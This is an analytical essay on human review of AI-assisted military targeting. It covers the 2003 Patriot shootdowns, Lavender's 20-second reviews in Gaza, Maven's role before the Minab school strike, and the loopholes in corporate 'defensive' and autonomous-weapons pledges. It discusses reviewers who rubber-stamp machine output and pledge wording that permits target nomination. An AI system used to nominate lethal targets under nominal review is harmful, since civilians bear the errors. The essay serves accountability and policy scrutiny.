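Armed forces rarely publish review times, rejection rates or error rates from real operations, so outsiders rely mostly on accident inquiries, leaks and interviews. These sources show a good deal about how people approved attacks in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Israel's war in Gaza, and the US campaign in Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

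The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks approaching objects by radar, classifies them with software, and shoots down the hostile ones with missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

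The British loss is the better documented of the two. On 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were broad. The Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers a radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly, had also failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure, and that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working normally.

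The Patriot's operators were newly trained. Their battery was working alone because vital parts of its communications equipment were still on the way to the Gulf, FlightGlobal also reports. The operators apparently believed a missile was heading for their own radar, and they fired under their self-defence rules. The Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, or one minute's flying time, when their missile hit it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A defence official quoted in the same report said the crew had followed a strict computerised procedure. In the American case, someone approved the shot that killed the Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to the headline of another entry in the database.

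The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry listed several contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine, the crew's training and the battery's "autonomous" operation, according to a summary the ministry published. In the United States, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defense secretary, examined the Patriot's performance and concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. It also criticised the means of identifying friendly aircraft and the failure to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

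The two inquiries seem to use "autonomy" differently. The British board meant that the battery was cut off from other units, while the American panel was concerned with how much the crew left to the system. A battery can be autonomous in the British sense even if its crew approves every shot. FlightGlobal blames the battery's isolation for the misclassification, but that doesn't explain why a jet met the criteria for a missile. The isolation more plausibly explains why nobody corrected the mistake.

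The crew do badly on the knowledge and time parts of the five-part test. They were new to the system, may not have known how loosely it defined an anti-radiation missile, and thought one was about to hit them. They could refuse to fire, but only by risking being hit. The limits on targets were also too weak, because the Patriots shared the sky with many friendly aircraft, unlike the naval gun far out at sea. Caplin reported that the battery was following its rules of engagement when it made the mistake, so following them more strictly wouldn't have saved the Tornado.

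Accountability was better in this case, because a minister explained the causes of the shootdown to Parliament within 14 months, although the inquiry found no single cause. But the problem was old. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying it was "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that nobody had ever properly fixed it.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

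Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military used Habsora, also known as the Gospel, to select buildings and other physical targets. At one point Lavender had marked 37,000 people, most of them suspected junior militants, according to a summary by Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace.

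One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day, and had "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers used the 20 seconds to check that the target was male, since the armed groups don't recruit women. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or seventeen 12-hour shifts. Spending ten minutes on each name would take more than 6,000 hours.

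Abraham also reported that military staff checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender before the military approved wide use of its list. They found that the system had identified 90% of them correctly, so 10% of its flags were wrong. The comparable figure for the invented vehicle detector over the town is 51%, not its 2% false-alarm rate. If the 10% held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to the armed groups. Nobody outside the military knows how many of them it attacked.

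A check on the target's sex would catch very few of these errors, however long the reviewer spent on it. It would remove a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had inherited a militant's phone.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

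The two sides agree that the military used software to organise intelligence about suspected militants and that people approved the targets. They disagree about whether the software itself marked people as militants and how carefully anyone checked. The directives show what analysts were supposed to do, but the officers described what they did, which is better evidence of practice. Still, six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit worked throughout the war. Review logs could largely settle how careful the checks were, but the military hasn't published them.

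Human Rights Watch has documented four Israeli digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that these tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, more review time would not help unless analysts could also get better data.

Another officer told Abraham that many people around him had lost someone in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that "the machine did it coldly, and that made it easier". This seems closer to relief at not having to make a painful decision, although Vision of Humanity treats it as an admission of automation bias. A person might welcome that relief without believing the machine was accurate, so training people to doubt its output might not change how they behave.

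The result of the five-part test depends on whose account is correct. If the officers described normal practice, reviewers had the authority to refuse but not the time or information to use it well. They might have known that about one mark in ten was wrong, but not which ones. Analysts passed targets to a more senior officer for confirmation, so the military could presumably identify who approved each strike, but that person may have known little about the target. "Suspected junior militant" is also a very loose limit when it covers tens of thousands of people. If analysts examined each person independently, as the military says, the reviews would do much better on knowledge and time, but the public still couldn't confirm that the analysts had done so.

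### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours of the war, about one every 86 seconds. By 9 April they had struck more than 13,000, according to Vision of Humanity. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Maven to manage its targets. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and compare them with the aims of an operation. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven helped staff do much of this in several minutes before the attack on Iran (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

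The 86-second figure doesn't measure how long an officer had for each decision, because planners chose the first day's targets before the war began and several people can review different targets at once. Vision of Humanity makes a similar mistake when it suggests that the campaign reached a US goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. It cites the remark by Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, about AI cutting work to seconds. But a faster process doesn't imply a particular number of decisions an hour, and even the first day's strikes averaged only about 42 an hour.

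Accounts of Claude's role differ. Human Rights Watch cites reports that US forces used Maven with Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Vision of Humanity describes a smaller role, in which Claude put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different tasks. Even the smaller role could affect an approval, for example if a summary left out the date of the intelligence. No published official finding connects Claude to the strike on the school in Minab.

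### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, has recorded at least 157 deaths and 95 injuries. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, and Vision of Humanity gives a figure of 175.

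The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By about 2017 it had its own entrance and a wall separating it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database.

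The site therefore entered Maven still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. According to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting, Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. No one stopped the target during the remaining stages of review, which traditionally involve imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

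Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven. These staff expected the system to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it isn't clear why. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, these staff believed the software was doing a check that its supplier had never promised. In Kahn and colleagues' terms, this is an error of omission.

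The Pentagon had also removed people who might have looked for the school. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of its civilian-harm units, cutting several teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. That team did not review the site. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have raised enough doubt to stop the strike.

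### What investigators have established

The evidence that US forces fired the missiles is strong. In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), the NPR host Sacha Pfeiffer says NPR has confirmed a preliminary Pentagon finding of US responsibility. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US was responsible. The US government hasn't publicly accepted responsibility, although ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had done so. According to Airwars, by June the US had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Revolutionary Guard base.

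Investigators have given different accounts of the intelligence. The Pentagon officials describe an old classification that nobody updated. The UN mission says the US relied on, but failed to verify, intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. Staff can correct an old classification by checking recent images, but they would need fresh information to confirm that a commander was in a building.

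No published inquiry has found that AI caused the strike. The officials call overreliance on AI one factor, along with old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. Their account doesn't describe an image-recognition error like the ones the invented vehicle detector makes. The file was wrong before it reached Maven, so a more accurate detector might have made no difference. Perez (2026) suggests in *AI, international law, and the Minab test* that an AI system trained on outdated data may have caused the strike. The public evidence points more clearly to an outdated database record, which staff could have corrected without retraining an AI system.

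Perez and the UN mission also disagree about the law. Perez argues that the failure to verify the target broke the rule on precautions, but that international criminal law doesn't treat such negligence as a war crime. The mission found that the US struck the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was a civilian object, and that this recklessness made the attack a war crime. That finding depends largely on what the people who approved the strike knew. If the 2019 note never reached them, it is weak evidence that they were aware of the risk, though it shows that the US military had information it failed to use. The White House and the State Department have rejected the mission's report.

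The Pentagon's report could answer many of these questions. In March, Hegseth said that a general from outside Central Command would lead the investigation and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). By October, officials were saying the report had been nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to delay its release until after the elections. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion. On 22 November, 72news.ru, a Russian news site citing The Atlantic, wrote that the Pentagon still hadn't given a cause for the strike.

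The strike does worst on the knowledge and accountability parts of the five-part test. Staff misunderstood what Maven checked, and nine months later nobody had publicly answered for the attack. Time was short in the last days of planning, but the school had been visible from space for almost a decade, so haste explains only part of the failure. Lawyers and commanders could have refused the target, though it isn't clear that the information they had gave them a reason to. The weapon was tightly limited. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so the Tomahawks hit where they were aimed. The same mistake could have happened with a paper file and no AI.

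### The military's case for AI

Armed forces argue that AI speeds up their work, makes attacks more accurate and so spares civilians. The evidence is best for speed, which matters most in defence. Patriot systems engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting in 2003, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. A crew working out each missile's path by hand could hardly have reacted in time. The Defense Science Board called the system a "substantial success" in a report that also criticised its autonomy.

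An attacker usually has more choice about the pace. American planners did have a reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force can't excuse a failure to take precautions by citing time pressure it created itself. That seems right for fixed sites such as Minab, because planners can check them well before the final days, even if surprise requires hitting many targets at once.

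There is less evidence of better accuracy. When British forces tried out Project ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, in Estonia in 2025, they presented its speed as a way to double the army's lethality. That claim does not address how often the army is right. The most useful evidence comes from functions that Palantir added to Maven after Minab. They re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

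Software of this kind could well save lives, because it gives a reviewer a reason to reject a target. But an anonymous report of "some anomalies" doesn't show how many bad targets the software misses. The software may also make the original problem worse if staff who already expected Maven to catch old intelligence now feel entitled to skip their own checks. Central Command could measure this by planting outdated files among the real ones.

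It is unknown whether AI has spared civilians overall. The US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency has counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in the war, according to Vision of Humanity. That count covers the whole war, including Israel's part, so dividing it by the 13,000 American targets would be misleading. Nobody can observe how many civilians would have died in the same campaign without AI, and without AI the campaign might have been much smaller.

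The Iran war is also a poor test of what AI could do with good safeguards, because the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven while cutting the staff who looked for civilians. It could have used some of the time it saved to check targets. If comparing one target with recent images takes 20 minutes, Central Command's former civilian-harm team of ten could have checked 1,000 targets in about three days of 12-hour shifts, while the one person left would have needed four weeks.

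## Telling offensive from defensive use

Suppliers of military AI often describe their work as defensive or "non-offensive", and Google is the best-known example. In March 2018, Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* revealed that the company was working on Project Maven and quoted a spokesperson as saying that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". The statement didn't define "non-offensive", and people inside and outside Google soon disagreed about whether it was true.

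### What Google's software did

C4ISRNET (2018) dates Maven to a Pentagon memo of 26 April 2017 and reports that Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, tied the project to the campaign against Islamic State. Maven's software was supposed to detect and identify up to 38 categories of objects in drone video, and the Pentagon could use it to track individuals as they came and went.

Google's spokesperson described a modest role for the company, supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. Anyone could already download TensorFlow and use it for any purpose, so a restriction on use could only have mattered for custom work. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that Google did such work. An internal timeline describes Google engineers continually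 improving the product with the military, including its user interface, and visiting the Air Force analysts who would use it. The core tasks were detection, classification and limited tracking, but the team was also considering "more challenging use-cases".

All of this belongs to the find and identify steps of the targeting process. The claim was probably accurate in the narrow sense that Google's software flagged images and a person decided what to do about them. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, similarly told employees that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or "be used to launch weapons".

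The claim looks much weaker in a broader sense. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) writes that Google's algorithms supported the project's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Manson rejects the label in an interview republished by TechYes. She had asked someone involved whether Maven was meant to help target offensive strikes, and he replied "yeah, of course", because the point of the intelligence was to take out high-value targets.

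### Why employees rejected the label

About 3,100 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints the full text. The signatories accepted that Greene had excluded "a narrow set of direct applications", but argued that once Google delivered the technology, the military could easily use it to help with those same tasks. Defense One's *Here's How Google Pitched AI Tools to Special Operators Last Month* (2018) describes the company as distinguishing targeting from developing tools to help targeters, but that distinction matters little to someone worried about who gets killed.

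Many of the signatories also objected that Google "should not be in the business of war", and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. No definition could have met that objection. A group of academics who supported them warned, in a letter excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Int'l Committee for Robot Arms Control writes letter in support of Google*, that the technology was "poised to become a basis for automated target recognition".

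TechRepublic's *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* reports that Google defended the work by saying it would save lives and spare people tedious tasks. Manson gives this some support, since she found that many of the military operators wanted to save American lives and reduce harm to civilians. But people can use the same output to protect or to attack. Kraus recounts that during a live American raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This may have protected the soldiers, and it also gave them the person's location.

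Google decided in 2018 not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that June, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

### Four ways to draw the line

Much of the argument over Maven came from people using "offensive" in different senses. At least four tests are in circulation:

- Step: a use is offensive if the software nominates, approves or engages targets. Finding and identifying objects is not offensive, and neither is assessing damage afterwards.
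- Physical effect: a use is offensive only if the software's output sets off force without a further human decision.
- Place and trigger: a use is defensive if any force that follows is aimed only at something coming towards a protected place or group.
- Purpose: a use is offensive if the user is trying to attack an enemy, and defensive if the user is trying to protect people or territory.

The phrase "flags images for human review" fits the step test, and Greene's assurance about launching weapons fits the effect test, but the employees were mostly thinking about purpose.

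The invented army could put its vehicle detector to five uses, all with the same error rates:

- Guarding a base. Cameras on the fence feed the detector, which aims and fires a fixed gun at military vehicles driving towards the gate. A crew supervises and can stop it.
- Protecting a convoy. A drone flies ahead of supply trucks and marks military vehicles near the road. An officer decides whether helicopters should attack them, even if they are parked.
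- Watching a border. Cameras on towers alert a duty officer when a military vehicle approaches from the other side. The system has no link to any weapon.
- Listing strike targets. The detector searches images of enemy territory and turns its detections into a list of proposed targets, which an officer reviews.
- Assessing damage. After a strike, the detector searches new images of the same place, and staff use the result to decide whether to attack again.

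| Use | Step | Physical effect | Place and trigger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a base | Offensive | Offensive | Defensive | Defensive |
| Protecting a convoy | Not offensive | Not offensive | Offensive | Defensive |
| Watching a border | Not offensive | Not offensive | Defensive | Depends on the army's plans |
| Listing strike targets | Offensive | Not offensive | Offensive | Offensive |
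| Assessing damage | Not offensive | Not offensive | Offensive | Offensive |

Every use passes at least one test, so a supplier that doesn't define its terms could call any of the five uses "non-offensive" without quite lying. The two tests closest to Google's assurances also give the strangest results. Under the effect test, a system that only picks targets for air strikes is not offensive, because an officer reviews the list. The gun at the gate fails both the step and effect tests, although it is what most people would picture as a defensive weapon.

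The purpose test is closer to what people usually care about, but outsiders can't observe a purpose, and the user can often describe it differently. A list of the enemy's rocket launchers is arguably defensive if those launchers are firing on the army's towns. The border cameras could warn of an invasion or show the army where the neighbour leaves the border unguarded.

Place and trigger are easier to observe. An observer can find out where a gun stands and, with more effort, what makes it fire. The test doesn't work very well for software that only supplies information, because the observer has to trace that information to any force that results from it.

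### Jervis on telling arms apart

The political scientist Robert Jervis examined a version of this problem in 1978, when writing about the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too. If defensive arms looked different from offensive ones, a peaceful state could protect itself without alarming anyone. Its neighbours would also get some warning of aggression, because an aggressor would first have to build offensive weapons. Governments could also agree to ban those weapons.

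At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, diplomats argued about whether offensive weapons could be told apart from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought they couldn't, because a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis concedes that no simple definition works and that many cases have no answer. But he thinks some distinctions are possible, and cites the British foreign secretary John Simon, who replied that practical people can recognise cases well to one side or the other even if no fine line can be drawn.

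Jervis calls a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of a state's territory but cannot enter the enemy's. Forts and fixed guns meet this criterion. Weapons with limited mobility, such as anti-aircraft missiles, are harder to classify because they can advance with the troops.

Even a weapon that only protects can make an attack safer. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield. He also cites a German foreign minister's 1936 prediction that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because France could no longer march into Germany.

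The convoy works in the same way. Suppose the invented army needs 60 truckloads of supplies a day to keep up an advance into enemy territory. If ambushes destroy 40% of the trucks, it has to send 100 a day and loses 40 of them. If the detector cuts losses to 10%, it can send 67 and lose about seven. Although the detector only protects trucks, it may let the army sustain an invasion that it otherwise couldn't. A supplier who says that its product "protects troops" may be right but leave out what the troops are being sent to do.

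### Why software is harder to classify

Jervis's criterion depends on physical features. A neighbour can see a fort, and a government usually needs some time to acquire an armoured force. The vehicle detector has no range or mount of its own, and the army can run the same file in the border tower and in the office that lists strike targets. To switch uses, staff change the input images and who receives the results, which might take an afternoon. The model doesn't need retraining, and satellite photographs wouldn't show the change.

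Maven began as a detection project and was later used to help with targeting. Kraus writes that after Google's contract ended, another company maintained Google's algorithms for the Pentagon until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The same year, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing how the newer Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. In 2022 the corps used Maven to help send Ukraine the locations of potential Russian targets, as many as 267 in one day. It called them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

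The employees had predicted that the military would extend the technology from detection to strikes, and the project did expand in that way. This doesn't show that Google's own code helped to choose targets in Ukraine, and the dates make that unlikely.

It is also hard to decide whether to judge a model alone or together with the weapon it serves. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, discusses a Pentagon trial of drone swarms that used the company's open models. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2026 that any such use would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker points out that whether it complies depends on whether a tool that turns speech into digital commands counts as helping to build a weapon. She writes that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system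 is the trigger", and so advises readers to be wary when companies say that their technology isn't for "offensive" or "kinetic" purposes.

She is right that the effect test directs attention to the part of the weapon with the least AI in it. Judging the whole system also has a drawback, because the army's weather forecasts and office software would then count as parts of a weapon. A workable middle position is to check whether an error in the component could change what gets attacked. The vehicle detector clearly meets that test, and so would the speech tool if an error in recognizing a map reference could send the swarm to the wrong village.

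Shoker suggests that companies use labels like Google's either to dampen criticism or because they misunderstand how people and machines share authority in war. The emails that The Intercept obtained give some support to the first explanation. In September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the media began to report that Google was secretly building AI weapons or technology to enable them. Her concern suggests that Google had reasons to choose a reassuring word over a precise one, though it doesn't make the later label false.

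### OpenAI's narrower claim

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and Anduril, an American defence contractor, announced a national security partnership that would initially focus on stopping drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), they planned to use Anduril's data on drone threats to train OpenAI's models to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real time". Anduril's press release (2024) includes a statement that the partnership would help ensure OpenAI's technology "protects U.S. military personnel".

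This claim is more informative than Google's because it names a kind of target. Using the models to pick out trucks for air strikes would clearly go beyond defence against drones, but it is hard to think of an equally clear breach of "non-offensive uses only". Shooting down an uncrewed drone also usually kills nobody.

By the step test, though, the OpenAI project went further than Google's. Google's software flagged images for an analyst, whereas responding to a drone in real time means jamming it or shooting it down. The announcement didn't make clear whether OpenAI's models would choose the response or only inform the person choosing it.

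Some OpenAI employees doubted that the limit would hold. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that they asked how the company would prevent use against crewed aircraft. In another comment on the company's internal forum, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*, an employee objected that defensive uses were still militarisation, and recalled that Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, began as an air-defence system. The objection to militarisation repeats the Google employees' broader objection, and calling a use defensive doesn't answer it.

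The wording had two gaps. An "initial focus" describes only where the work starts, so the companies committed to nothing about what comes next. The announcement also didn't limit where the army could use the system. A defense against drones could protect a base at home or a column advancing into another country, and Jervis's point about Egypt applies to the column.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used different wording in February 2026. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he said he would ask for a Pentagon contract that excluded "autonomous offensive weapons", among other things. That phrase covers only weapons that are both autonomous and offensive. The list of strike targets is offensive by most tests, but an officer reviews it, so it isn't autonomous. The gun at the gate is autonomous, but the army would call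 it defensive. The phrase doesn't clearly exclude any of the five uses, though it would exclude the loitering munition over the town.

### Labels that someone can check

A defensive label can be meaningful if it is specific. Suppose the supplier sells the detector only as part of the base gun, and defines "defensive" to mean that the gun is bolted to a concrete block, has a range of 800 metres, and fires only at vehicles driving towards the gate. An army can't send this gun into the town to hunt for trucks, and an inspector can confirm the mount by sight and test the range. The gun comes close to meeting Jervis's criterion for a purely defensive weapon. The Pentagon relies on a similar idea when it exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend bases.

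The mount and the range are harder to change than the rule about incoming vehicles. They are part of the hardware, so changing them takes work that people would probably notice. The rule is software, and an update could remove it overnight. The gun could then shoot at any vehicle within 800 metres, which would endanger people nearby, but it would still be useless for an invasion. The hardware therefore limits the damage if the software rule fails. A supplier that sells the detector as a separate file can't claim this protection, because the file comes with neither a mount nor a range.

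Weapons mounted on ships and vehicles fall in between. The short-range Phalanx gun, for instance, goes wherever its ship goes. It can protect an attacking fleet, although it would be a poor weapon for the attack itself.

Such a label helps a reader judge where the army can use the weapon and against what, but it doesn't guarantee that the weapon will hit the right targets. The detector at the gate will still flag some civilian vehicles, and the crew will have to stop the gun each time. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were defensive by any ordinary standard.

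## Reading what a pledge promises

A label such as "defensive" is usually one phrase in a longer text, and the other clauses can strengthen it or leave it with almost no effect. Companies publish these texts as principles, as open letters or as usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with a product. Seven questions help a reader to take one apart:

1. Whom does it bind? It may bind the company, its resellers or only its customers.
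2. Which verb does it use? Promising not to develop something is different from promising not to sell it or not to permit it.
3. What is the object? "Weapons", "autonomous weapons" and "injury to people" cover different things.
4. What are the exceptions?
5. Who decides what the words mean in a doubtful case?
6. Who can change the text, and with how much notice?
7. What happens after a breach?

Suppose the company that sells the vehicle detector announces, "We do not build autonomous weapons." This pledge covers the company but not a reseller. It rules out only building, so the company could still sell the detector to a firm that puts it in a loitering munition. The term "autonomous weapons" leaves out the list of strike targets, because an officer reviews that list. The pledge is also in the present tense, so it doesn't commit the company to anything next year. It doesn't address the remaining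 four questions.

### Whom the words bind, and from doing what

In June 2018, Google promised in its principles that it "will not design or deploy" AI in four areas, including weapons. These verbs clearly cover work by Google's own engineers. It is less clear whether they cover renting computing power to a ministry that designs and deploys its own model.

This gap came up in 2022 over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and machine-learning tools to the Israeli government. Google workers and Palestinian activists cited the principles when they asked the company to withdraw, according to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*. A Google spokesperson replied that the project was for everyday work in fields such as finance and healthcare, and was not directed to "highly sensitive or classified workloads". That may have been true, but it described how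 the customer was expected to use the tools, and the pledge's words "design or deploy" do not restrict the customer.

The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of July 2018 uses much broader verbs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, organised this open pledge, whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" such weapons at any stage, from development to trade and use. "Support" could plausibly cover a firm that only hosts the weapons' software.

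The pledge binds only those who signed it. The Future of Life Institute (2018) counted 2,400 individuals and over 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind. ITPro's *Tech pioneers vow not to develop AI-controlled weapons* notes that Apple was absent and that only some employees signed at Microsoft, IBM and Amazon. An engineer's signature may affect what work they accept, but it doesn't bind their employer.

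Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, made a narrower promise in October 2022. Fortune (2022) quotes their pledge that they "will not weaponize" their general-purpose robots or robotics software, and "will not support others to do so". The second half matters because the companies were mainly worried about their customers. Boston Dynamics' chief executive mentioned "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots already on the market, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). But the pledge is about putting weapons on robots. If the invented army ran the vehicle detector on an unarmed robot's camera and fired artillery at whatever it found, nobody would have weaponised the robot in the ordinary sense.

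Usage policies, by contrast, mainly bind customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach its model Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller. This broad coverage is useful because armed forces often buy software through contractors. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the industry, reports that after OpenAI relaxed its policy in 2024, two critics drew attention to Microsoft, a defence contractor that resells OpenAI's tools. Still, readers can learn fairly little from a usage policy about what the supplier itself will agree to build.

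### How "principal purpose" leaves general tools open

Google's 2018 ban covered weapons and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. Fortune (2018) objected that it was unclear which weapons this meant. The larger difficulty is telling whether the ban covered technology that nobody would call a weapon.

Suppose 95 of the vehicle detector's 100 customers are road authorities that use it to count traffic, and the other five are armies that use it to list targets for air strikes. By any ordinary reading, the detector's principal purpose is counting traffic, so its maker could comply with the wording of Google's promise even though the armies use it for targeting.

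The words "or implementation" close part of this gap. If the company builds a special version for one army, with a screen that ranks vehicles for attack, that version has its own purpose and the road authorities no longer matter. The company's lawyers could then point to the word "directly" and argue that the software only informs an officer, who causes the injury. Google's text doesn't settle that argument. But it does say Google would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions, so custom work would presumably have faced more scrutiny.

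The clause therefore mainly restricted custom weapons work and did very little to restrict an army that bought generally available products. Alongside it, Google explicitly said that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. A model that can find stranded vehicles for rescuers can usually be used to find enemy vehicles as well.

### How "direct autonomous weapons" leaves nomination open

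OpenAI's best-known limit has a different gap. When OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026, it listed three red lines, including "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems".

Suppose the invented army uses a model from a supplier with this rule. It gives the model all its images of the town and asks for a ranked list of vehicles to attack. If the model performs like the vehicle detector, it lists about 20 vehicles, half of them civilian. An officer looks at each one for a few seconds and approves 15, and the army fires missiles at their coordinates. The missiles aren't autonomous weapons, because a person selected each target, and the model didn't direct the missiles. This use doesn't break the rule, although the model's list determined which vehicles the officer considered.

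OpenAI confirms this reading in its principles published on 8 July 2026. It says that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process need "heightened scrutiny". It also rejects a fixed line between offence and defence, because the same operation may count as either, depending on its purpose and context. This position is more candid than a "non-offensive" label, and it is probably right, for the reasons illustrated by the five uses of the vehicle detector.

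The principles also qualify the red line. OpenAI doesn't support systems that find, select and attack targets autonomously "without appropriate levels of human authorization and human-defined operational parameters". By implication, it could support such a system if the authorisation and parameters were appropriate. People don't have to decide on each action, as long as they make informed decisions about the type of target, the duration, the area and other conditions of use. A loitering munition that spends an hour searching for tanks to attack in an empty desert might well meet those conditions.

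OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the post that introduced the principles, repeats the short red line and calls it consistent with them. The two are consistent only if "autonomous weapons systems" means systems without enough human authorisation, or if "direct" has some narrow meaning. The contract is reportedly also narrower than the red line. It rules out independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

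Accounts of a pledge tend to leave out qualifications like these. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in November that the July principles bar the military from using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The phrase comes from the accompanying post, not the principles themselves.

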